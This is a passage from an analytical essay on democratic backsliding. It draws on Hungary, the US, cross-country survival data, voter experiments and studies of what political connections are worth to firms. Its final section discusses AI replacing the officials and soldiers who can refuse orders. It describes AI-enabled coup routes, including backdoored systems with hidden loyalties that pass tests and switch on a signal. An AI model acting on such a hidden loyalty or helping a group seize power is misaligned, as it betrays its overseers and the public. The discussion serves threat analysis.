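- In September an appeals court kept a block on his order restricting mail voting, while the Supreme Court was still considering the same case. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court hands Trump a loss on mail voting* (2026) reported that states had already begun to send out ballots for the midterm elections.

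The answers to the four questions therefore differ from those for Orbán's Hungary. Individual deals have become common for large companies that need something from Washington, and the president can often withdraw them at will. For everyone else, general rules still govern most transactions. American courts enforce rights against the government more reliably than Hungary's did, although a company may lose clients or a merger while it waits for a ruling. Outsiders can still organise freely. Prominent lawyers resigned from some of the firms that settled, and they could join a rival or open their own practice because the White House does not license lawyers.

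### Force and the limits of both cases

Both governments relied mainly on money and official approvals. Orbán's allies gained contracts and advertising, and Trump's targets feared losing clients, contracts or approvals. Neither leader needed soldiers for this, so a government can turn some rights into privileges without concentrated violence capacity. That capacity may matter more for staying in power afterwards. Once Orbán had lost, he had no means of ruling against a hostile majority, and there is no sign that the army or police would have helped him try.

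Trump has used force more than Orbán did. He sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles in 2025 and sought to use them in Chicago and Portland against the wishes of local officials. He also pardoned people convicted over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, including some who had assaulted police officers, so future attackers might reasonably expect pardons too. In December 2025, however, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois. Fear of troops or rioters also doesn't explain why law firms settled.

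The largest open question in Hungary is what the promised new constitution will contain, and whether it will protect Fidesz as well as Tisza. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, visited Budapest in October to review the July amendment, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). Its opinions are not binding, but they would give outsiders a standard for judging Magyar's government. The first important case in which the reshaped Constitutional Court has to rule against Tisza will be more informative than those opinions.

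In the United States, the appeals court seems not to have ruled on the law firm orders by late 2026, and the Supreme Court may ultimately decide the matter. It is also unclear whether companies will go back to relying on general rules after Trump leaves office. His successor could repeal the orders, give up the golden share and leave clearances to career officials. If the successor instead kept these powers and used them against Republican law firms, that would be stronger evidence of reversion than anything Trump has done so far, because the change would have outlasted the leader who began it.

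## Cross-country records and voter experiments

Estimating how often access closes requires records of democracies that survived as well as those that failed. Political scientists have compiled several, some covering more than two centuries. These records track elections and limits on government but contain little information on whether anyone can start a firm. Since a reversion closes politics as well as business, however, recorded democratic breakdowns should be at least as common as reversions, provided that raters notice when elections have stopped deciding who governs.

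### Income, age and survival

Rich countries are usually democracies, either because they are more likely to become democratic or because they are more likely to stay that way. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found that income mainly helped existing democracies survive. Many poor democracies fell, but no democracy fell with an income per person above $6,055 (in 1985 prices), the level in Argentina in 1975, the year before its army overthrew the government. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development and the International System*, argued that development also makes countries more likely to become democracies.

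A democracy may survive because it has become secure, or because nothing has tested it yet. The political scientist Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) uses a statistical model that assumes some democracies are consolidated, with practically no risk of reversal, while others are transitional and could still fall. Nobody can observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, so the model estimates the probability from the country's characteristics and how long its democracy has lasted. Richer democracies were more likely to be consolidated. Among transitional democracies, however, wealth did not delay a reversal, and only recessions were associated with a higher risk. If Svolik is right, a rich democracy that never consolidated has no special protection in a recession, which fits Weimar Germany.

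Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used a longer record and four sets of ratings:

- Polity scores countries from -10 to 10 and counts those with 6 or more as democracies.
- Freedom House, an American organisation, classifies countries as free, partly free or not free.
- Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg, relies mainly on surveys of experts.
- The Lexical Index records whether a country meets basic electoral conditions, such as competitive elections in which almost all adults can vote.

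Excluding cases of foreign occupation, he found that no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. The richest to fail was Hungary, which both Freedom House and V-Dem downgraded in 2018, and the oldest was Greece in 1915.

Hungary's failure also shows that an income threshold is only the income of the richest democracy to have failed so far. By these ratings, Hungary failed at roughly twice the income that had seemed safe in 1997. That comparison puts Argentina's 1975 income at about $12,700, adjusted for American inflation between 1985 and 2011, because Treisman's figures are in 2011 prices.

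Treisman also found that, in Polity data going back to the early 1800s, coups caused 44 percent of democratic breakdowns, elected leaders who undermined democracy caused 49 percent, and invasions caused 8 percent. Coups have become much rarer, so most recent breakdowns have come from within elected governments.

He then estimated each country's annual risk from its income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and several other characteristics. Under Polity's definition, a democracy 2.7 times as rich as an otherwise similar one had about half the risk. For the United States in 2018, the estimated chance of falling below Polity's threshold was 0.04 percent a year. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise that risk to Chile's level in 1972, the year before its coup.

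In the same model, Germany's risk in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, was only about 5 percent, or 115 times the American risk. The model isn't necessarily wrong, because most countries with a 5 percent risk will survive the year. But a low annual risk is less reassuring than it looks, especially when many countries face it for decades.

### What a record without failures can prove

The following calculation is an illustration with round numbers. Suppose that rich, long-established democracies have gone through 1,500 country-years without a reversal. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so 50 countries followed for 30 years would supply 1,500. If the chance of a reversal is p in each country-year, and every country-year is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no reversals is

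(1 − p)^1500

The probability of a record without reversals is 5 percent when p is about 0.2 percent, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.2 percent the 95 percent upper bound on p.

At an annual risk of 0.2 percent, a single country has about a 6 percent chance of a reversal over 30 years. Across 25 countries, the chance of at least one reversal in that time is about 78 percent, because the chance of none in 750 country-years is 0.998^750, or about 22 percent. The true risk could be far lower than the 0.2 percent upper bound, but a record of this length without a reversal would not rule out one somewhere within a generation.

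We can repeat the calculation with Treisman's estimates for the United States, as if 25 countries all faced the American risk and it stayed constant.

| Rating | What counts as failure | Estimated US risk per year | Chance of at least one failure among 25 such countries in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index | No longer an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 0.015% |
| Polity | Score falls below 6 | 0.04% | 26% |
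| V-Dem | No longer an electoral democracy | 0.07% | 41% |
| Freedom House | No longer "free" | 0.6% | 99% |

Most rich democracies are younger and poorer than the United States, so their real risks are probably higher. Estimates of the risk range from almost impossible to almost certain, partly because raters use different thresholds for a reversal. A country whose rating drops from free to partly free has not necessarily become a limited access order. Treisman warns against taking his exact numbers too seriously.

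Country-years are not fully independent, though. Sweden in 1981 was much like Sweden in 1980, so observing it for a second year adds little. Shared American support also links the records of different countries. If the 1,500 country-years contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 0.2 percent a year to 1 percent.

Dependence between countries also changes the chance that any of them reverts. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year for each country, the chance of at least one reversal among the 25 within 30 years is 78 percent if the risks are independent. If the countries would either all revert in the same year or all stay open, the chance is 6 percent, but a reversal would affect all 25. The expected number of reversals is about 1.5 in both cases. The real world lies somewhere in between, since a depression or a new technology that every government can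 buy would raise the risk in many countries at once.

### The dispute over democracy ratings

These calculations assume that we can tell when a democracy has failed. V-Dem's latest figures make this harder for the United States. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 in 2025. The rating for Congress's checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while that for the courts' checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

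V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral rather than a liberal democracy, meaning elections are still competitive but other limits on the government are weaker. Experts re-rate most aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair.

The richest country in Treisman's data to lose liberal democracy status by V-Dem's standard was Poland in 2016, at $25,000 per person. The oldest liberal democracy to lose it was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person in 2018 and had been a liberal democracy for half a century. Whether a rich, old democracy has ever failed therefore depends on whether losing liberal status counts as failure. Losing that status alone probably shouldn't count as a reversion, since Portugal was still plainly a democracy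 after 2020.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote a commentary, published with the report, that defends the data's quality but calls some of the report's conclusions overstated. They point out that the boundaries between categories are arbitrary, so two countries on opposite sides of a boundary may be very similar. They also object to population-weighted averages, which large countries such as India and the United States can drive. Weighted by population, global democracy is back to its 1978 level. If every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level, 10 percent below its 2012 peak.

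Little and Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become stricter raters as they read more about threats to democracy. For example, a rater might have given 3 points out of 4 in 2005 to a government that put pressure on state television, then, after years of news about Hungary, given another government 2 points for doing the same thing. The average score would fall even though governments were behaving no worse. V-Dem uses a statistical method to adjust the scores of strict and lenient raters, but it assumes that their standards stay constant over time.

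To avoid this problem, Little and Meng collected indicators that need little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election and whether the constitution limits the leader's terms. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in the 2010s as in the 2000s. Leaders reached their term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018 and tried to evade them 60 times, all in authoritarian or hybrid regimes and with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were murdered. In 2020, the average of Little and Meng's main indicators was close to its highest level ever, although with countries weighted by population it dipped from about 2018.

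They concede that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such indicators can't detect, but think anyone who claims this needs stronger evidence. Their indicators also mostly concern elections and leave out many civil liberties. The data end by 2021, so they cannot support or contradict V-Dem's rating of the United States in 2025.

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, challenging both Little and Meng's data and their conclusions. They stress that every democracy measure has to balance covering the whole concept against the potential for bias. Counting election defeats reduces bias but leaves out much of what people mean by democracy.

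*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel and colleagues, 2024) uses observable facts to predict the scores of existing democracy indices, which reduces the effect of any recent change in the raters' standards. The predicted scores still show backsliding, but it starts later and is milder than in some of the original indices, and the average level of democracy falls modestly at most. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) wrote that all sides agree that at least some countries are backsliding.

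The global average matters less here than whether expert ratings or election results would detect a reversion in one rich country. Hungary suggests that we need both. At the end of 2025, V-Dem rated it an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections aren't fair enough for it to count as a democracy. Four months later the government lost an election and left office, which observers relying on V-Dem's category might have thought very unlikely. Someone who counted only election defeats would have seen a popular party winning in 2014, 2018 and 2022, and missed the exemption for the media merger and the reshaped Constitutional Court. Little and Meng's indicators would also miss Trump's orders against law firms. Expert judgement is probably better at spotting the early stages of a closure, and election results are better at showing whether voters can still reverse it.

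### Whether voters punish leaders who restrict competition

In Weingast's coordination game, open access survives if citizens are willing to give something up to defend each other's rights. Surveys that ask people whether they support democracy do not measure this willingness well, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Treisman reanalysed a study by Christopher Claassen that combined 52 survey questions from many countries between 1988 and 2017. In weaker democracies, public support fell before democracy scores did. In liberal democracies there was no relationship, and in Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States support tended to rise while the quality of democracy fell. People who say they support democracy may disagree about what threatens it, or may care more about other things when they vote.

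Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tried to measure that trade-off in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They showed a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 Americans a series of made-up contests between two candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a randomly assigned party, background and set of policies. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Because these positions were also random, any difference in votes between candidates with and without them must come from the positions or from chance.

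Respondents punished undemocratic candidates, but not by much. On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of the vote. In contests that resembled real ones, where the candidates' parties and policies lined up in the usual way, the loss fell to about 3.5 percent. Strong partisans were the least willing to abandon their own party's candidate. A loss of that size could decide a close race, but a candidate in a safe district could ignore it.

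Graham and Svolik checked the result against a real election. In 2017 Greg Gianforte, a Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote, after many people had voted by post. He won the seat, but when they compared postal votes with votes cast on the day, they found that he had lost support mainly in politically moderate precincts.

Experiments in other countries have mostly had similar results. In Venezuela, Svolik found that the most polarised voters were the least willing to punish candidates who broke democratic rules. In 2023 he and colleagues reported that in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine, supporters of the illiberal right and people disengaged from politics were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates. Tolerance therefore varies a lot within each country, and a leader may need only the tolerant voters if they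 already make up most of his party.

The experiments could overstate how much voters punish violations, because they describe each one in a single plain sentence and nobody defends it. Real leaders defend what they do, as Orbán and Trump did, and voters who hear both sides may not see a violation at all. The experiments could also understate the punishment, because respondents may react less strongly to an imaginary legislator than to a president who shuts down a newspaper they read.

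In 2026, Hungarian voters removed a government that had restricted competition, but they did so after sixteen years, and many may have cared more about living standards or corruption. The election therefore doesn't settle whether voters punish governments for restricting competition. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to compare voters who had the same economic complaints but different views of the courts and media.

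### New technology and closed markets

The cross-country records and the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of a large fall in the cost of coercion. Governments in the records acquired new tools, including machine guns, radio and computerised files, but they all still needed large numbers of soldiers, police officers and clerks. The records therefore don't show what happens when a government can do without most of them.

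This also affects how we should interpret income. Treisman notes that educated and technologically skilled citizens are better able to monitor and resist leaders. If wealth protects democracy because governments need such people, the protection could disappear if governments stop needing them, even as income keeps rising. A model based on past data would still estimate a very low risk, because it measures only income. Candidate-choice experiments have a similar limitation, since voters can punish a leader only while elections are held and officials accept the result.

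The economic half of an open access order is also hard to see in these studies. V-Dem's experts do rate whether laws are predictable and officials impartial, but these are small parts of an index dominated by elections, civil liberties and checks on the government. Its headline score might barely change if ministers began to favour friendly companies while elections and newspapers continued as before. The undemocratic positions in Graham and Svolik's experiment concerned matters such as polling stations, courts and journalists. We can't tell from their results whether voters would punish a politician for steering contracts to his allies, particularly if those contracts brought jobs to their town.

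## Studies of what political connections are worth to firms

The market value of a company's political connections is a rough measure of how personal a country's economic rights have become, an aspect of open access orders that democracy ratings mostly miss. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect. If general rules decide who gets a licence or a contract, a company gains little from having a friend in government, so its share price shouldn't move much when that friend gains or loses power. If officials hand out licences and contracts as selective privileges, investors will pay more for the company's shares because of the friendship.

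The measure is rough partly because companies also gain from general policy. Ferguson and Voth's *Betting on Hitler* (2008) cites an estimate that American tobacco companies were worth 13 percent more under George W. Bush than they would have been under Al Gore. That gain went to tobacco companies in general, whether or not their managers knew Bush. To measure the value of a connection, researchers have to compare companies that have different connections but are affected equally by policy.

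### How an event study works

Researchers usually estimate the value of political connections with an event study, which measures how share prices react to unexpected news. Suppose two steelmakers are each worth 100 million, and a director of one of them is close to an opposition leader. One Monday the opposition leader unexpectedly takes power, and the stock market as a whole rises 2 percent. In the past, both companies' shares have usually moved one and a half times as much as the market, so we would expect both to rise 3 percent. The unconnected steelmaker does, but the connected one rises 9 percent. Its abnormal return is the difference between its actual and expected returns, or 6 percentage points. Investors seem to think the director's friendship is now worth 6 million more than it was on Friday.

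The full value may be higher, because investors may have partly expected the news. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the friend holding power before and after the news, and V is the full value of the connection, then

abnormal return = (p₁ − p₀) × V

If investors had already given the opposition leader a 40 percent chance, the 6 percent abnormal return reflects only the rise in probability from 40 to 100 percent, and the connection is worth about 10 percent of the company's value. Connections can therefore be equally valuable in two countries but produce very different abnormal returns, depending on how surprising the news was.

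Comparing the profits of connected and unconnected firms would be simpler but less reliable. A connected firm may spend most of what it gains on maintaining its connections, and a good manager may be good at both making money and building political connections. A manager's ability doesn't change within a few days, so a sudden change in the share price is better evidence of what the connection is worth.

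### Rumours about a ruler's health

Fisman, in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), studied Indonesia under President Suharto, its authoritarian ruler until 1998. A Jakarta consulting firm had scored the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 for how much their profits depended on political connections, and the groups belonging to Suharto's children scored 5. The groups had 79 listed companies. Between 1995 and 1997, investors heard bad news about Suharto's health six times. Each time, share prices fell more at the companies that depended more on connections.

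The gap also grew with the seriousness of the rumour, which Fisman measured by how far the Jakarta market fell beyond what other Asian markets could explain. For every 1 percent of that fall, a company one step higher on the scale lost about 0.28 percent more. He asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 percent. On that assumption, his regression implies an extra loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each step, or 23 points between the most and the least dependent companies.

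Dependent companies might be more sensitive to bad news of any kind. To check, Fisman looked at the days after Indonesia floated its currency in 1997 and the days after large falls on the American market, and found no such gap. The main weakness is the figure of 23 points, because it extrapolates from rumours to a death that never happened while Suharto was in office. His fall in May 1998 was no use as a test, because the currency was collapsing, there were riots, and his successor was an old ally. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes the figure as 23 percent of firms' value on average, although it is the gap between the most and least dependent companies.

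Fisman and four co-authors later looked for a similar effect in the United States, using Vice President Dick Cheney's heart attacks and other surprises in his career. They estimated the value of ties to him at zero, with a small margin of error. This is probably the fairest comparison between the two orders, because the events were so alike. But a vice president has much less formal power than Suharto had, so news about an American president's health would be a closer match.

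### Berlin in early 1933

The event in Ferguson and Voth's study was Hitler's appointment as chancellor. They counted a company as connected if one of its managers or supervisory board members had given money to the Nazi Party, Hitler or Göring, or had backed the party politically, for example by signing a petition for Hitler's appointment. By that definition, 115 of 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange were connected. They were on average five times as large as the others and made up more than half of the market's value.

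Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in connected companies rose by about 7.2 percent and shares in other companies by 0.2 percent. After allowing for differences such as size and dividends, Ferguson and Voth estimate the gap at 5 to 8 percent. There had been no significant difference in the previous two months.

The gap between connected and unconnected shares moved with the Nazi party's prospects. Connected shares did 4.9 percent better in the month to mid-August 1932, when the Nazis had just won their largest vote so far, but lost about half of that lead after Hitler's talks about joining the government failed. His appointment as chancellor in January 1933 brought a relative gain of only 1.9 percent, perhaps because recent governments had been so short-lived. The following month, which included the Reichstag fire and the March election, brought another 4.5 percent. Most of the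 rise therefore came before 23 March, when parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. Investors had begun to pay more for firms with access to him while most of the old statutes were still in force.

The gains were far larger than what companies had paid. IG Farben gave 400,000 Reichsmarks at a fundraising meeting on 20 February, apparently the largest single donation there, and Ferguson and Voth estimate that about 86 million of its rise in market value came from its Nazi connections. The donation didn't account for all of that, since IG Farben was a giant company and investors may have known of other links. Still, a return that large should attract many imitators in an open market, and this one did not.

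Ferguson and Voth suggest that Hitler's rise surprised many businessmen, that others stayed away out of distaste, or that the Nazis concentrated on a few sympathetic businessmen. The framework would predict the last of these, because a dominant coalition limits its membership to keep rents high.

The value of a Nazi connection barely changed when Ferguson and Voth accounted for which companies stood to gain from rearmament, using a list of likely arms suppliers that the army had drawn up in the 1920s. They also found that connected companies did better than unconnected ones in nine of the eleven industries they examined. Their data have gaps, though. Many shares rarely traded, some companies from the industrial Ruhr were missing, and secret donors may have been counted as unconnected.

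A bigger weakness is that two months of share prices reflect what investors expected, not what companies later got. An early tie to the party did not give a company lasting rights. Albert Vögler of Vereinigte Stahlwerke had helped finance a circle that advised the Nazis on economic policy, but Göring still took the Salzgitter ore fields from the steel companies in 1937.

### The price of exclusion

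In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) studied the loss of Jewish managers at companies on the same stock exchange. They collected the names of people in about 30,000 senior positions at 655 companies. People of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of these positions in 1932 and almost none by 1938. At companies that had employed Jewish managers, they had made up an average of 22 percent of the managers.

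Share prices at these companies fell by about 10 percent compared with companies that had no Jewish managers, and they had not recovered by 1943. Dividends and returns on assets also fell. Only companies that lost many of their university-educated managers, or many of their links to other firms, were affected. Huber and colleagues still found the loss when they controlled for ties to the Nazi Party. They also found it in a group of companies that the government favoured, so political favour didn't make up for losing capable managers.

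The study estimates part of the output lost by exclusion, one of the four quantities in the earlier worked example, but not what a tie to the rulers was worth. Huber and colleagues calculate that the dismissals reduced the market value of Berlin's listed companies by 1.8 percent of a year's national income. That is a one-off fall in the value of all future profits. If investors wanted a return of 5 percent a year, it would equal lost profits of only about 0.09 percent of national income each year.

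The regime could easily ignore a loss of that size. The total loss was much larger, because the figure leaves out small businesses, universities, hospitals and the victims' own losses. The figure also comes from comparing affected companies with unaffected ones, so it misses any damage both groups shared.

### A Treasury secretary in a crisis

Political connections can be valuable to firms in open access orders too. On 21 November 2008 the press reported that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues examined 603 American financial companies. They counted a company as connected if its executives had met Geithner officially in 2007 or 2008, or had sat on the same non-profit boards as him. As a cruder check, they counted companies based in New York City as connected.

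Financial companies connected to Geithner gained about 6 percent more than others after one full trading day, and about 12 percent more after ten. They lost value in January 2009, when unpaid taxes threatened his nomination. The fall makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the November gains.

The biggest problem is that the government rescued Citigroup over the same weekend. The rescue might have raised the shares of similar companies, many of which also had ties to Geithner. The result still held when Acemoglu and colleagues dropped Citigroup and the companies whose shares usually moved with it. They also compared connected companies with unconnected ones of similar size, debt and exposure to bad mortgages.

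Acemoglu and colleagues do not think investors expected corruption. Congress had just given the Treasury control of a $700 billion rescue fund with few fixed criteria, and officials in a hurry tend to call people they already know. The other four Treasury secretaries in the study brought connected companies no significant gain, and shares in Goldman Sachs fell when the president nominated the firm's chairman as Treasury secretary in 2006. The connections seem to have been valuable because officials had unusual discretion during the crisis.

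This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one appointment in one emergency. It is also only partly reassuring. If bank rescues had followed general rules, knowing the secretary would have been worth little even in a panic, so part of American finance did depend on personal access for a few months.

### Who wins public contracts

Many companies that depend on the government have no listed shares, so researchers also look at who wins contracts. *Grand corruption and government change*, by Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, uses large datasets of public contracts to examine how a change of government affected which companies won them in Hungary and the United Kingdom. Politically favoured companies won 50 to 60 percent of the central government market in Hungary and 10 percent in the UK.

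The British figure is a useful baseline because it suggests that an open access order can have a fair amount of favouritism in its contracts and remain open. The Hungarian figure seems to reflect more than a slightly higher level of the same favouritism. However, a new government may have honest reasons to change suppliers, and any such study has to separate these from favouritism. A share of contracts also doesn't measure how much taxpayers lost.

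Baránek and Titl (2020), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, estimated the loss from favouritism in Czech public procurement by matching company representatives with their party affiliations. Favouritism raised a contract's price by 8 percent of its estimated cost, with no gain in quality. It did not raise the price of contracts that the European Union partly funded, which received extra oversight.

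Extra oversight may not work everywhere, since Orbán's allies in Hungary became rich largely through EU-funded contracts. One possible reason is that outside auditors can find a rigged tender but usually depend on national prosecutors and courts to act on it.

Similar methods could show whether connections have become more valuable in the United States since January 2025. Event studies would be difficult, because Trump has announced broad tariffs and exemptions within days of each other, and share prices react to both. The government's stakes in chip companies are another difficulty, since investors may value its backing as a shareholder.

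Requests for tariff exemptions would be a cleaner test if many companies asked for relief on similar goods. Researchers could compare applicants who gave money to the president's party with applicants who gave to the other party or to nobody. If the president's donors won more often, and lost that advantage when the other party took office, exemptions would be working as selective privileges. Researchers would also have to check that the donors hadn't won because they hired better lawyers.

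### What would count as a sign of reversion

| Event | Estimated value of a connection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death of Suharto (extrapolated) | 23 points between the most and least dependent companies | Fisman |
| Nazi takeover, 1933 | 5 to 8 percent | Ferguson and Voth |
| Geithner's nomination, 2008 | 6 percent after a day, 12 percent after ten trading days | Acemoglu and colleagues |
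| Bush's election, 2000 | Republican-linked companies gained 3 to 5 percent on Democrat-linked ones | Earlier study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues |
| A senator's change of party, 2001 | About 1 percent | Earlier study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues |
| News about Dick Cheney | Zero | Earlier study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues |

The size of the gain in share prices can't by itself distinguish open access orders from limited access ones, since connections to Geithner apparently raised share prices more than connections to the Nazis did. Part of the explanation is that banks run on borrowed money. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, its shareholders own 5, so a rise of 0.6 in the value of its assets makes their shares 12 percent more valuable. The same rise would add only 0.6 percent to the shares of a company with the same assets and no debt.

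The ranking also depends on whether the effects are measured against company value or national income. Ferguson and Voth calculate that the gains of connected companies in Germany equalled 5.8 percent of the value of the companies in their sample, compared with a loss of 0.7 percent for Republican-linked companies in the American market in 2001. As shares of national income, the two effects were almost the same size, at 0.7 and 0.8 percent, partly because the German sample was small relative to the economy.

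Whether the gains recur is more informative than their size. The American gains in 2008 came during an emergency and did not appear with other Treasury secretaries. In Indonesia the gap opened in all six episodes over more than two years, before the Asian financial crisis. If investors in a rich democracy began to bid up shares in firms connected to each new president or minister in ordinary times, that would be a much stronger warning than a larger jump during a panic. It would be stronger still if the gains passed to firms connected to the other party after an election, because the practice would then have outlasted the leader who began it.

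It also matters how widely the premium is spread across industries, because a reversion affects ordinary companies as well as those that depend on the state. Arms makers and troubled banks have always needed the government, so a premium for connected food producers or machine builders would be more worrying. Ferguson and Voth found that connected firms in both industries had a premium in 1933. A rise in the number of companies that appoint politicians to their boards despite having no public contracts to win would also be more worrying.

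A reasonable standard, though a matter of judgement rather than a statistical threshold, would be a gain of several percent that recurs under successive governments, without a crisis, in industries that sell little to the state. The American estimates in the table fall short of this, but the studies all predate 2025. Germany in 1933 meets the industry criterion, but it had a single takeover during a depression, so it can't show whether the gain would recur.

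Event studies can also miss a reversion that has already happened. If investors expect the ruler's friends to win, the share prices of the friends' firms already include the advantage, and an event study can't detect it until the ruler's position is in doubt. Fisman could measure the value of Suharto's favour only because investors feared he might die. Share prices also contain no information about people who never started a company because they knew nobody in government.

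## AI as a substitute for soldiers, police and officials

A government that turns rights into favours depends on many people to do it. Clerks have to deny licences, police officers have to arrest people who object, and soldiers may have to keep legislators out of parliament. Any of them can refuse, but if AI did their work, a government could close access without their consent.

### Why refusal limits a ruler

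On the night of 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Soldiers entered the building, but enough legislators reached the chamber to vote down martial law within three hours. The special forces commander later said that he had been ordered to drag the legislators out and had not done so because the order was illegal. Yoon denied giving the order. If the commander's account is right, the attempt failed partly because one officer refused.

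*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain the government they serve. A government can't too badly harm them or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services.

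Kulveit and colleagues worry less about coups than about people in general losing influence as AI replaces their work. They apply the same reasoning to taxpayers. Most governments need educated workers who pay taxes, whereas a state that lives off oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens.

A plot that needs many people's cooperation is harder to carry out, which protects a country even if most of them would obey. Suppose a plot needs ten army and police units, each with an invented 90 percent chance of obeying, and the units decide independently. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If AI that always obeys does the work of eight units, the plotters need only two human units, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Real units don't decide independently, because each watches the others, as in Weingast's coordination game. A few early refusals can therefore spread,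 and a few early successes by the plotters can end all resistance.

Soldiers' and officials' refusal to carry out orders has never protected everyone equally. In the American South, white men willingly joined paramilitary groups, and registrars turned Black voters away. A government that wants to exclude an unpopular minority may find all the help it needs without AI. Refusal matters more when restricting access would hurt the soldiers' and clerks' own families and neighbours, as a reversion that reached ordinary applicants would.

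### Losing the check without a plot

Governments could remove this check without meaning to. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because an army without AI may lose to one that has it, and because AI can work around the clock. AI that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. A minister who automates a tax office only to shorten queues would also remove officials who might have refused to audit the opposition's donors.

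AI will probably replace office workers before soldiers, because most office work consists of reading, judging and writing. Suppose 200 clerks issue trucking licences, and the minister wants to delay applications from people who gave money to the opposition. He has to tell many of the clerks, and any of them can refuse, leak the instruction or quietly ignore it. If a single AI system issues the licences, he only has to change one instruction, and perhaps only a few engineers would know.

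In ordinary times, the same system might treat applicants better than the clerks did. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. A system that applies the statute to every applicant comes closer to giving them impersonal rights than a clerk who favors his relatives. The danger depends on who can change the system's instructions, whether it keeps a record that ministers can't erase, and whether an applicant can put that record before a judge. A legislature could settle these questions before the ministry buys the system.

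That safeguard requires judges who do not themselves depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could come to draft laws and help decide cases, which might make the law too complex for people to use without AI. Whoever controlled the courts' software would then have some influence over whether courts enforced rights against the government.

AI could also refuse orders. A police officer may be afraid to disobey alone, but copies of one model usually respond to the same order in much the same way. If one copy won't draw up a list of opponents to arrest, the others probably won't either. But whoever controls the model can retrain it so that no copy refuses, which no government can do to its police.

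### Three routes to a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power: making AI loyal to one leader, building hidden loyalties into it, or gaining exclusive access to strong capabilities.

A head of government could openly have military and police systems obey him personally instead of the law. Dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and a police force of drones and robots could end that dependence. But generals, legislators and judges could see the plan and would have time to object while the government was installing the systems. This approach is therefore most dangerous where a government already controls the legislature and the courts.

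An army might buy an AI system with a hidden loyalty, which passes its tests and obeys its officers for years, then switches to someone else on a signal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to create such a loyalty, including backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyberattacks. The plotter could be a foreign enemy, an employee of the company that built the system or a politician already in office. Armies would struggle to rule this out, because a test shows only how a system behaves in the situations the testers thought of.

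A group with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's would not need soldiers at the start, because it could use the AI to plan, break into computer systems or design weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that build them. Companies may then keep them there, since AI that does AI research helps the leading company extend its lead. The paper warns that this could let power build up undetected and disrupt democratic institutions. It recommends that companies limit who can use their strongest systems, set up a board to oversee internal use and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do.

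Governments could gain exclusive access too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a system would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that a race would require developing it quickly and in secret, without public input. They assume the military advantage for the sake of argument, so their reply is an objection to the view that superintelligence could defeat foreign armies without creating danger at home. It doesn't show that such a system is possible.

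### Cheaper coercion in the worked example

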